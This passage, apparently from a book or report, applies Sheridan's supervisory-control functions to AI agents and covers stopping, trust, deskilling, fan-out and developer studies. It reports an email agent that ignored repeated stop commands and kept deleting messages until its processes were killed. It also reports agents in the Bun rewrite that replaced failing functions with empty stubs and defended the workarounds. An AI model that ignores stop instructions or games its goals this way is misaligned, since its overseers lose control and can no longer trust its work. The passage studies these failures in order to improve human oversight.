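The agent began deleting old messages. At 6:00 pm Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, one of them annotated with a plan to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the computer running it and "killed all the processes on the host", according to her message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026). The agent afterwards admitted breaking her instruction and apologised.

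Accounts differ on the damage. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international incident monitor, reports hundreds of deleted emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete them. Both depend on Yue's story. One command in her screenshot moved messages to the trash, where mail services usually keep them for a few weeks, so she may have been able to recover them.

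It is also unclear why the messages had no effect. The program may have held them back until the agent finished its current stretch of work, or the model may have received them and kept working. Yue couldn't tell which from the phone, but the remedy was the same either way.

### What makes a timely stop possible

The most important difference between Yue's two attempts is that a typed "stop" works only if the program delivers it and the model acts on it, while ending the processes requires neither. The program and the model were the parts that had gone wrong. SUPERMAN's red button worked the same way, since an arm without power can't move, whatever its program contains. For an email agent, withdrawing its access to the account would also work, and the user could do that from a phone.

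A stop that cuts all power can make an arm drop what it is holding, and killing an agent halfway through a change can leave files inconsistent. SUPERMAN also had a gentler STOP button for ordinary use, and supervisors of agents likewise need both a full stop and a gentler one.

Reversible actions give the supervisor more time to intervene. If an agent can only move emails to a folder that empties after 30 days, a user who notices the next morning can still undo everything. Delaying an action has a similar effect, as when a mail program waits a few minutes before sending. The Patriot crew could abort the missile in flight, but they had only moments to suspect the target and act.

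Bainbridge bases the choice of response on how much time the operator has. Manual shutdown is practical if the process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If it can fail within seconds, as a pressurised water reactor can, the response has to be automatic. If that isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Between these extremes, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking. An aircraft in flight is harder to handle because the crew have to stabilise it and can't just switch it off.

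The person who notices the problem must also be allowed and willing to act. Gaube and colleagues list authority among the preconditions for intervening, along with skill, willingness, an accurate picture of the situation and coordination with others. When they analyzed a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other. They also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. Yue had full authority over her own inbox, but for several minutes she couldn't use that authority because she was in the wrong room.

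Authority can also be held too far from the people who need to act. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. The batteries fired no more missiles in that campaign, but no more ballistic missiles came within their reach either, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done.

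## Learning: what the supervisor gains, records and loses

Learning, the last of Sheridan's functions, covers remembering salient events, revising a mental model of the machine, and planning differently. Summer Yue could do all three after an agent ran through her inbox. She could remember that the agent started deleting after the program condensed its input. She could revise her mental model to recognize that an instruction given at the start may be lost during a long job. And she could change her next plan, perhaps by denying the agent permission to delete. A person who remembers only the fright may give up on email agents and then lose an instruction in the same way on a long coding job.

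According to Hawley and colleagues, Sheridan gave the mental model such importance because a good one lets the supervisor predict how the process will behave in new situations, whereas a memory helps only when the same thing happens again. Building the model takes time, and Hawley and colleagues advise first-time users of an automated system to expect a debugging period in which they find out what it can really do. Sheridan and Hennessy wanted the computer to keep a history of its operation so that operators could look up what had happened and when, and learn from one another's experience as well as their own.

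### Lessons that the supervisor writes down

Learning differs from training in that it changes the supervisor rather than the model. Instruction files and agent memory (notes that an agent saves and reads in later runs) are harder to classify. They store the supervisor's lesson as text for the machine to read, but the model does not change, and the supervisor may not either.

Developers use these records a great deal. Park and colleagues found one who had told the agent to record every mistake in a file called MISTAKES.md. Another held a retrospective after each milestone, in which the agent wrote or edited skills and saved what it had gathered as memory. Some preferred to turn a lesson into a hook, a small program that runs automatically at a fixed point in the agent's work, because a hook doesn't rely on the model to apply the lesson. The researchers tagged 1,114 excerpts in a sample of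 30 Reddit threads, and 230 of them concerned updating such records, more than any other activity except review. That figure reflects what people like to discuss online, and the developers the researchers watched at work treated updating the records as optional.

Park and colleagues therefore replace Sheridan's "learn" with "update assets". The two are separate activities, as deleting the file would show. A shop owner who wrote the warning about the nightly overwriting would still know about the problem. If the agent wrote the warning and the owner never opened the file, nothing would remain. Had the file been kept, the next run would have gone better, but the owner would have planned it exactly as before. An owner who reads the agent's notes once a month and changes their plans as a result is learning, even though the agent wrote the notes.

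A supervisor who relies on the file alone is unprepared for any job it doesn't cover, while one who relies on memory alone has to repeat the lesson to the agent each time and doesn't pass it on to colleagues. Some developers in the study also kept records for their own use, such as a document describing what a piece of code was supposed to do or a note on where they had stopped.

A written lesson can also be wrong. An agent may misdescribe why it failed, and recording the wrong cause will mislead later runs. Other lessons go out of date, such as a warning about 20-minute tests that someone has since made faster. Adding the date and the reason to each lesson would make it easier to tell which ones still apply.

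### Trust as a learned estimate

A supervisor's mental model includes an expectation of how the machine will behave, and this expectation is the core of trust. Sheridan and Hennessy describe trust as, at least in part, statistical confidence in what a part of the system will do. In their account, its two dimensions are whether the supervisor can predict the consequences of an action and whether those consequences are desirable. If an agent always forgets to update the documentation, the omission is undesirable but predictable, so the supervisor can add a reminder to every prompt.

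Later experiments support the importance of predictability. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged operators' trust more than a large, constant one. An operator who knows that a pump always delivers 10% too little can compensate by asking for about 11% more.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They argue that feeling plays a large part in trust and that people rarely calculate it. Treating trust as an estimate therefore better describes what trust should track than how people form it. Trust alone doesn't determine what people do, since an operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on.

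As a doctoral student of Neville Moray at the University of Illinois, John Lee studied how operators' trust in automation changes with experience. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant. The plant had three automatic controllers, and operators could choose between automatic and manual control. The simulation included temporary and continuous faults, and operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

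In the first experiment, a fault affected trust over several trials. Lee and See describe this effect as exponential, largest at first and then shrinking. Suppose a fault lowers trust by four points on a ten-point scale, and each good run recovers half of the remaining loss. Trust is then two points below its old level after one good run, one point after two, and half a point after three. When a fault persisted, trust fell until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

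The second experiment examined how operators chose between automatic and manual control. Operators who trusted a controller less than they trusted themselves tended to take over by hand, and those who trusted it more tended to leave it on. A statistical model based on ratings of trust and self-confidence, together with each operator's individual bias, accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of the controllers. Part of this close fit may reflect people's habit of carrying on as before, because a time-series model of this kind also draws on earlier values. The third experiment repeated the result with different faults. In the fourth, operators looked more often at controllers they did not trust.

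People can misjudge their own ability as well as the machine's. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system, even though the system was modelled on their own performance and did exactly as well.

Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See add two requirements. Resolution means that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust. Specificity means that trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time. The shop owner may have good reason to trust an agent with product descriptions and none to trust it with refunds. Operators' trust was specific in the plant experiments, where a fault in one controller did not lower their trust in similar, independent ones. Specific trust may be harder with an AI agent, which writes a refund command as fluently as a product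 description and gives the owner no separate dial for each.

Experience doesn't always correct a bad estimate. When an automatic controller became reliable again, operators' trust did not fully recover. Lee and See suggest this was because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see the controller working. Too much trust can also persist, because people look less often at a machine they trust and so miss some of its faults. Automation that starts badly and then improves earns less trust than its later performance deserves. A supervisor can easily correct unjustified distrust of an AI agent by letting it attempt the job on a copy and comparing the result with their own.

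### What a run of successes proves

Even a supervisor who notices everything learns less from success than it may seem. Suppose an agent fails on each run with the same probability *p*, independently of its other runs. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that *n* clean runs leave plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

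*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Clean runs in a row | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The approximation is slightly too high for short runs (for a run of 10 it gives 3/10, or 30%, when the exact figure is 26%) and very close for runs of 60 or more.

Sixty clean runs, perhaps three months of regular use, are still compatible with a failure rate of 5%. At that rate, a supervisor who then delegates ten jobs a day could meet a failure every other day. The 5% is an upper limit rather than a best guess, since an agent that bad would produce 60 clean runs only about one time in 22. But an agent that fails 1% of the time would produce them more than half the time, so 60 clean runs can't establish that an agent's failure rate is below 1%. A single failure among the 60 would raise the upper limit to about 8%.

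The calculation also assumes that the supervisor notices every failure. If they notice only half, 60 apparently clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 10%.

The weakest assumption is that *p* stays the same. When a developer releases a new model version, the 60 runs come from a version the supervisor no longer uses. The new version is probably better on average, but it may fail in new places, just as the models that did best with complete instructions in Huang and colleagues' experiment did worst with incomplete ones. Old runs are still useful evidence because successive versions have much in common, but how much weight to give them is a matter of judgement. If the supervisor gives each old run a quarter of its former weight, the 60 runs count as 15, and the limit rises from 5% to 18%.

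A new kind of task weakens the inference in the same way. If only ten of the 60 runs involved refunds, the limit for refunds, based on those ten, is 26%. Yue's success with a small test inbox, for example, was weak evidence about her large one. Supervisors may also create this problem themselves, since a series of successes is a natural reason to hand over harder work.

A supervisor can recover some of the evidence by saving past tasks, especially those the agent failed, and rerunning them on each new version. Twenty saved tasks would be too few to establish a low failure rate, but rerunning them would quickly show whether an old fault had returned.

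### Whether supervising erodes the skill to supervise

While supervisors learn about the machine, they may lose some of their knowledge of the work, as Bainbridge argued. Recent studies outside control rooms test whether experts lose skills they already have and whether beginners acquire them at all.

The best-known evidence of loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a comparison from four Polish centres, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarizes. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% for the 648 colonoscopies they did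 without AI.

A drop of six percentage points matters to patients, but the study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so differences between the patients in the two periods, or some other change, may explain it. The 2026 review searched for direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI and found only this study.

A later Norwegian trial suggested the opposite. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

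| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors did better with AI. Pedersen and colleagues had expected this gain to last, but it did not once they allowed for differences between patients.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Both express the change as an odds ratio, where 1 means no change and lower numbers mean a loss. The Polish result was 0.69, with a plausible range of 0.53 to 0.89. For the experienced Norwegian doctors it was 0.93, with a range of 0.76 to 1.12. A modest loss, with an odds ratio between 0.76 and 0.89, would fit both. The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and beginners normally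 improve over two years, which could hide a loss. In both countries, the doctors still handled the camera and made the decisions, so these results may understate the effect on people who hand over the whole job.

The clearest evidence on beginners comes from a randomized trial in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Fifty-two programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, completed two tasks with it. Half had access to an AI chat assistant that could write the full solution, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. The quiz tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which Shen and Tamkin chose because people need these skills to check an AI's code.

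The group with AI scored 17% lower, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation, and was not significantly faster. The newsletter Engineer's Codex reports median times of about 19.5 minutes with AI and 23 without, and says the largest gap in scores was on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin attribute the higher scores of the group without AI to encountering errors and resolving them unaided.

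They also watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How the programmer used the AI | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 22 min | 35% |
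| Had it debug the code repeatedly | 31 min | 24% |

The 26 people were spread over six patterns, so each row describes only a few of them. The programmers also chose their own way of working, so the high scorers may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The table suggests that asking for explanations protects learning, but the trial did not test this.

The trial measured learning over about half an hour, and, as Anthropic points out, the quiz covered concepts participants had used only minutes before. Shen and Tamkin had also told them to finish as fast as they could, which discourages people from stopping to understand. On the other hand, the assistant was a chatbot running GPT-4o, now an old model, and present-day agents leave their users even less to do. InfoQ (2026) describes the participants as mostly junior engineers, but according to the trial's own table more than half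 had been coding for at least seven years, so programming experience evidently did not prevent people from learning less when they skipped the work.

Skill loss matters because the machine is sometimes wrong or unavailable, and it matters especially for the skills a supervisor uses to judge the machine's work. A programmer who can't debug has trouble seeing that an agent's repair is wrong, and more trouble taking over. Losing some other skills matters less. Few people regret that accountants have become slower at long division, and Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering the exact form of a command will matter less as AI tools spread.

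### What might slow the loss

The most direct remedy is to keep doing some of the work. Park and colleagues quote a developer who periodically rewrites one risky function by hand, "just to keep the map in my head". Other developers wrote the difficult architectural parts themselves, or read the agent's reasoning as it worked so they could write better prompts next time. The closest experimental support comes from an adaptive automation experiment in which a short period of manual control improved monitoring afterwards. That experiment tested attention within a session, though, not whether a skill survives months of disuse.

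Hawley and colleagues recommend regular simulator sessions for the parts of a job that operators no longer do, citing the same remedy for pilots who rely heavily on automatic flight. They also warn that ordinary practice doesn't always maintain the skills needed in extreme situations. Crews also need to practice together, because automation means they have to coordinate less often.

For people who never had the manual skills, Hawley and colleagues suggest an order of training spread over a career. Operators would first learn to monitor and intervene, then to learn from experience and teach the machine, and only then to plan, with periods of real work in between. Hawley and colleagues report no test of this order. By contrast, someone who starts using an AI agent today begins by planning, often for work they have never done by hand.

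Asking the AI for explanations takes the least effort and, judging by the six patterns, is the most promising habit for programmers. A proper test would randomly assign people to ask for explanations, do a share of the work by hand, or delegate freely. Some months later, it would count how many faults each group catches in an agent's work. Shen and Tamkin's trial came closest, but it only compared people who had AI with people who didn't, and it ended the day it began.

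## How the functions repeat over time and across several machines

Supervisors repeat the five functions many times, some far more often than others. Sheridan and Hennessy drew the functions in a row, from planning to learning, with three loops running back along the row.

### The three loops

The short loop stays inside monitoring, which they define to include small adjustments. The operator of the hot-water tank sees that the water is at 58 °C, raises the target by two degrees, and looks again a few minutes later. The intermediate loop runs from intervening back to teaching. If a valve sticks, the operator takes over, drains some water by hand, and then programs the controller to stop filling at a lower level. The long loop runs from learning back to planning. After a winter of sticking valves, the operator might decide that the controller shouldn't fill the tank at night, when nobody is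 there.

The shop owner goes through the same loops when telling a running agent to use British spelling, when stopping an agent and rewriting its instructions, and when deciding after a bad month not to delegate refunds at all. The delays can be much shorter than in a plant. When an agent finishes a job in five minutes, the owner can run it several times in a morning, learning from each run before planning the next, but still learns about rare failures slowly.

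Supervisors can also repeat a short loop of functions when the problem needs a longer one. For example, an owner may correct the same mistake in every run by intervening and teaching, when changing the plan might remove it for good.

### Starting, running, failing and repairing

The importance of each function also depends on what the process is doing. Sheridan and Hennessy distinguish four modes and set the five functions against them in a grid for assessing a particular system. Monitoring is the only function they mark as relevant in all four modes. Their definitions of the other functions, and a note relating the modes to the loops, indicate which modes those functions matter in.

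| Mode | The supervisor's characteristic work, besides monitoring | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Normal starting and stopping | planning what to automate and when to shut down; teaching the computer to start and stop things | intermediate for minor changes, long for major ones |
| Normal operation | adjusting set points while automatic control continues | short |
| Fault during operation | intervening to take emergency action by hand | intermediate for minor faults, long for major ones |
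| Maintenance, with the process off | intervening to maintain or repair | not specified |

A major fault requires the long loop because restarting the old routine isn't enough. If the tank bursts, someone has to decide whether to run the process the same way again.

An AI agent normally starts with a task prompt. Maintenance is easy to overlook because the agent never has to shut down for it, so the owner has to set aside time to delete outdated lines from the instruction file, withdraw permissions the agent no longer needs, and rerun saved tasks on a new model.

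### Why the order is not a timetable

According to Chen and colleagues, the functions typically occur in Sheridan's order and may repeat during a task. The order mainly reflects what each function requires. The supervisor needs a plan before teaching the machine, an idea of what it should be doing before monitoring it, a reason before intervening, and an event to learn from.

Supervisors can overlap functions, skip them or inherit their results from someone else. A supervisor can plan tomorrow's job while monitoring today's, and many runs need no intervention. An operator who comes on shift monitors work that colleagues have already planned and taught to the machines. Those colleagues have to pass on the plan, because without it the operator can't tell whether someone lowered a tank's level on purpose or the tank is leaking.

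Poor planning or teaching also creates more work later. Chen and colleagues say that the need for monitoring and intervening depends on the quality of the planning and teaching, and that complex tasks need more of both. But a supervisor sometimes has to see a draft before finishing the plan, as with the shop owner's checkout page.

### One engineer and eleven days: the Bun rewrite

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large project in enough detail to follow it through the cycle. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Bun was 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Many of Bun's bugs came from using memory after releasing it, or from never releasing it. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes, so Sumner wanted to move the whole program to Rust. He used an unreleased version of Claude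 Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025.

His plan drew on an earlier pass through the long loop. Bun had begun as a line-by-line conversion of another program from Go to Zig, and from that he had concluded that converting everything at once works better than converting piece by piece, which leaves temporary code behind. He also decided that the Rust code should look like a direct translation, and postponed improvements. He would use Bun's existing tests to check whether the new code worked. They were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could test either version.

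Sumner then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide called PORTING.md. A group of agents wrote a second file on how long the program needs to keep each piece of data in memory. Other agents checked the two files for contradictions, and Sumner read them himself. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

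He taught the agents through these files and about 50 workflows, which are programs that run many agents in a loop. In a typical loop, one agent wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and another fixed them. The reviewing agents saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning. At the peak, about 64 agents were running at once.

Sumner spent most of the eleven days monitoring the workflows and reading their output for problems. When he found one, he usually had Claude change the workflow, which is the intermediate loop, instead of repairing the code by hand.

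| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| About two minutes in, agents sharing one folder began setting aside or discarding one another's unfinished changes | A rule in the workflow against slow commands and against any version-control command except one that saves a specific file |
| The work then went too slowly | Four copies of the project, with 16 agents working in each |
| Told to get everything to compile, Claude replaced functions that failed to compile with empty ones, and wrote long comments defending workarounds | A rule that reviewing agents must reject any workaround that needs a paragraph to justify it |
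| Some tests used up the machine's memory, disk space or network connections | Limits on memory and processing enforced by the operating system |

The rule for the reviewers took effect within a few hours. The limits on the tests worked less well, and the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Sumner writes that the limits were necessary because the tests needed "stronger isolation than 'please'".

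Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Once every test passed on all six platforms, Sumner checked that the tests were really running and none were being skipped. He also tried a range of commands himself, checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the two versions, and read "a lot of the code" with the Zig and Rust side by side. He then merged more than a million new lines into the project but waited to release them to users as a finished version.

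The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, although the tests made over a million checks. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, a certain kind of check in Zig always runs the code inside it, but Rust leaves the equivalent check, and the code inside it, out of the released program. One such check contained a step that the program needed, so a feature worked in the developers' version but broke in the users' version.

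Afterwards the team went through 11 rounds of automated security review. They also set up a system that continuously feeds test input to Bun's parsers, the code that interprets input. It passes any bug to Claude, which proposes a fix for a person to review. Sumner presents these as continuing work and doesn't say what he would plan differently next time.

He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, but he works for the company that makes the model and gives no figure for his own hours. The project also suited agents unusually well because, unlike a shop owner's request for a nicer checkout page, it had an old program that defined the correct behaviour in almost every case and came with tests that could check the new one automatically.

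### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have a rough formula for "fan-out", the number of machines one person can look after. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, the time a person can leave it alone. Let *L* be that time and *A* the attention the robot then needs before it can continue.

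With *N* robots, a supervisor who attends to each in turn needs *N* × *A* minutes for a full round. A robot can work alone for *L* minutes after the supervisor leaves it, so the round can last at most *L* + *A*. Setting the two equal gives

*N* = *L*/*A* + 1.

If a robot can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, one supervisor can handle up to six such robots. Attending to all six takes 24 minutes, so the supervisor returns to the first robot just as it needs help again and has been busy the whole time.

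Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of uncrewed aircraft, argue that this leaves out waiting. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. They add the waiting time *W* to the attention:

*N* = *L*/(*A* + *W*) + 1.

With 2 minutes of waiting, the estimate falls from 6 to 20/6 + 1, or about 4. Adding *W* to *A* treats the waiting as lost working time for the supervisor. That fits a supervisor who sits idle, unaware that a machine has stopped, better than one who is helping another machine.

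Considering the operator's workload leads to a similar answer. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, four robots keep the supervisor busy for 16 minutes in every 24, or 67% of the time, and five would raise that to 83%. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, who studied several operators sharing a group of robots, also found evidence in a simulation that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

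Both versions of the formula assume that the machines are alike and independent, so that work on one never disturbs another. They also assume that the supervisor can solve only one problem at a time and that *L* and *A* stay the same however many machines there are. Cummings and Mitchell offer their version as an upper limit on how many vehicles someone could control, not as a prediction.

The "+ 1" counts the machine that the supervisor is attending to, so it also assumes that this machine keeps working in the meantime, as a car does while someone steers it. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, avoid the problem by dividing a robot's whole working time per command by the attention it needs. An AI agent that has stopped to ask a question does nothing until it gets an answer. In the first example, the supervisor therefore looks after 6 agents, but an average of only 5 are working.

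### The experiments behind the estimate

Olsen and Wood tested their formula with simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. They used three types of robot with identical controls. One stopped at any obstacle, another bounced off and tried to get closer to its goal, and the last planned a path around the obstacles it could see. In early sessions many of the paid students did not try very hard, so Olsen and Wood organised races with cash prizes. In each race, eight people competed, each controlling 18 robots.

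| Robot | Average number kept working, many obstacles | Average number kept working, fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path | 5.1 | 9.1 |

People controlled all three types of robot in the same way, so if the formula holds, each type should need the same attention time. This is calculated by dividing a robot's working time per command by the number of robots kept working. In the race with many obstacles, the results were 3.1, 2.8 and 2.9, which did not differ significantly. The pattern was weaker at the extremes. When the robots were so limited that people could barely keep one going, the attention time changed, apparently because people spent their time entering commands instead of planning.

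Olsen and Wood first tried to measure how long a robot could work alone by leaving it alone. This consistently overestimated the time, because people redirected robots before they got stuck, gave them short, safe goals, and watched them unnecessarily. *L* therefore depends partly on the supervisor. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) builds on this by separating the time a robot can manage alone from the time a person believes it can. In a new study, the two most common formulas both overestimated how many robots people could handle. The less accurate a person's belief about a robot's ability, the further they fell short of the number of robots that ability would allow.

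Olsen and Wood also suggest that attention has four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and giving the command. The first two should take longer as the number of robots grows, so *A* is not constant. Their results give some support to this. When they made the bouncing robots faster, people kept fewer of them working, and each robot took less attention.

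Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times in an experiment where twelve people, most with some flying experience, each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to attack air defences. The computer gave some people only a table of times, some a visual timeline, and some a timeline with warnings of busy periods and suggested changes. For the rest, it armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

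Most of the waiting occurred because the operator hadn't noticed that an aircraft needed attention. This caused 63% of the waiting when the mission needed few changes of plan and 72% when it needed many. Including all the waiting lowered the estimated capacity by 36% with the most automated version of the computer's help and by up to 67% with the other versions. The people who received warnings and suggestions did badly when the mission changed often, because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft.

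These percentages are rough because only three people had each kind of help. Everyone supervised four aircraft, so the experiment shows how waiting changes the estimate but didn't test whether people could handle the estimated number. Cummings and Mitchell also couldn't separate out the time lost in switching between aircraft, because mouse clicks don't show when an operator has remembered what an aircraft was doing.

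Other studies have found very different limits. Chen and colleagues report limits of about 16 missiles in a simulation and about 17 aircraft for air traffic controllers, with lower numbers for vehicles that need more manual control.

### Running several AI agents at once

Developers who run several AI agents usually settle on a small number. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers at Microsoft's research organisation. Most ran two to four sessions at once, most commonly three. Their peaks ranged from three to eight, though one developer also handed small, separate problems to 20 cloud agents. They typically started a second agent because they were waiting for the first.

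If an agent can work alone for twice as long as the attention it then needs, the formula gives a limit of three agents. Many agents can't work alone for much longer than that. Anthropic found that half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a supervisor who needs 30 seconds to read each result and reply could look after 45/30 + 1, or 2.5, agents. Longer runs don't necessarily raise the limit, because they leave more to review. If a 20-minute run takes 20 minutes to review, the limit is two agents.

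All 14 developers described extra work in coordinating and monitoring the sessions. Some of it came from switching between them. One developer returned to a window and "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot". Seven kept written logs of decisions and results, partly so that they could pick up a session where they had left it. Waiting also added work, as when a developer returned to find a session stuck on an unanswered question. Like the operators of the simulated aircraft, the developers often missed the moment when they had to step in.

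The sessions also depended on one another. Eleven of the developers divided the work so that no two agents would edit the same code. One developer who had let agents' work overlap found that reconciling the differences took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

Long and colleagues then built a tool to reduce these burdens. It suggests which tasks can safely run side by side, logs each session, and has a dashboard that flags agents waiting for an answer. Sixteen developers, most fairly new to running agents in parallel, worked on small sets of coding tasks for 20 minutes with the tool and 20 minutes without it.

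| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Tasks finished, out of six | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Tasks finished per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agents people felt comfortable supervising in future | 2.6 | 4.0 |

The tool didn't significantly increase the developers' sense of control or their reported success in redirecting agents. The developers also didn't have to review or merge the code, which is the most time-consuming part of the job. A developer responsible for the result would have to give each agent more attention and could therefore supervise fewer. The test shows that better displays reduce waiting and switching, but not that one person can take responsibility for the work of more agents.

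A supervisor who tried to read everything could not keep up with one coding agent, let alone several. Long and colleagues cite measurements of agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while adults read about five.

Sumner could run 64 agents because he did not attend to each one. The compiler, the tests and the reviewing agents found most of the faults, and the agents followed shared instructions, so one change to a workflow could correct many agents. Sheridan and Hennessy described such an arrangement in 1984, with one supervisor and one computer directing many lower-level controllers, possibly through several layers. It works less well for a shop owner whose five agents do unrelated jobs, because each job needs its own plan and corrections. Shared instructions also spread mistakes. Sumner's goal of getting everything to compile could be met with empty functions, so every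 agent given that goal could make the same mistake.

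## Whether five functions describe the supervision of AI agents

Sheridan worked out the five functions for robot arms and process plants. An AI agent takes instructions in English, can draft its own plan and often finishes within minutes, so supervising one could be a different kind of work. In the most direct test, Park and colleagues had developers draw how they supervise their own coding agents and compared the drawings with Sheridan's list.

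### Nineteen developers draw their workflows

Park and colleagues recruited 20 people who regularly used coding agents and had at least three years' experience in software development or in research that relies on it. One couldn't use their normal agent during the session, which left 19 people with 3 to 26 years of experience. Each brought a task from a current project, such as fixing order errors in a trading program or adding sound effects to a game, and worked on it for up to about 40 minutes while sharing their screen and thinking aloud.

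The researchers then explained Sheridan's five functions, told participants they didn't have to follow them, and gave them about half an hour to draw their own way of supervising. Participants divided the job into stages, put the stages in order, marked where they returned to an earlier stage, and considered whether the diagram would fit their other tasks and other developers.

The researchers built a common set of stages from the first eight sessions and checked it against each of the other 11. They removed one stage and added one loop, and stopped when later sessions produced no new stages or loops. Seven stages remained: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets.

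Planning changed least of the five functions. One participant's plans covered the situation, the success criteria and what to watch out for, which is close to Sheridan's idea of planning. But planning also included the first part of teaching, because the developers gave the agent their plans unchanged. "Teach" therefore covers only later corrections.

Monitoring split into three stages. Developers still watched the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes, but they described "wait" as something separate. One participant used the time to plan the next job, and another watched YouTube. Deciding that the agent can manage alone is a function of supervision. Brooks and Sheridan's 1979 list called it "trust", which the later lists dropped. The developers had just seen a version without trust and added something like it back.

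The third part of the split is review. Sheridan counted the assessment of results as monitoring, which makes sense for a hot-water tank that runs continuously, but a coding job ends and leaves something to examine. One participant explained that a plan can't capture everything they intend, that the agent fills some gaps by guessing, and that the guesses become visible only in the finished work. Developers also reviewed in several passes, for example running the tests first and then trying the feature by hand.

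Intervening is no longer listed separately, because developers do it at several points. While watching a run, they sometimes send an extra prompt without stopping the agent, much like the small adjustments that the 1984 definition counted as monitoring. When something is fundamentally wrong, they stop the agent and go back to planning. After review, they either prompt the agent again (teach) or change the code themselves (manual fix). Stopping the agent is therefore only an arrow from monitoring back to planning. That suits short jobs on files a developer can restore, but it understates the importance of stopping in cases like Summer Yue's inbox, where the difficulty was getting the agent to stop.

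Learning became "update assets", which means recording lessons in files the agent reads later. As the shop owner's warning about the nightly overwriting showed, a supervisor can learn without updating the files, or update them without learning.

The study's main weakness is that participants saw Sheridan's list, shown as five boxes joined by loops, before making their own drawings. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this may have anchored the drawings. Participants kept planning and monitoring, but this is weak evidence for Sheridan because they had just read the words. They added waiting and review, which is better evidence because nothing on the list suggested either. The sessions were also short, the participants knew that someone was watching, and all of them were writing software.

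### What developers discuss online

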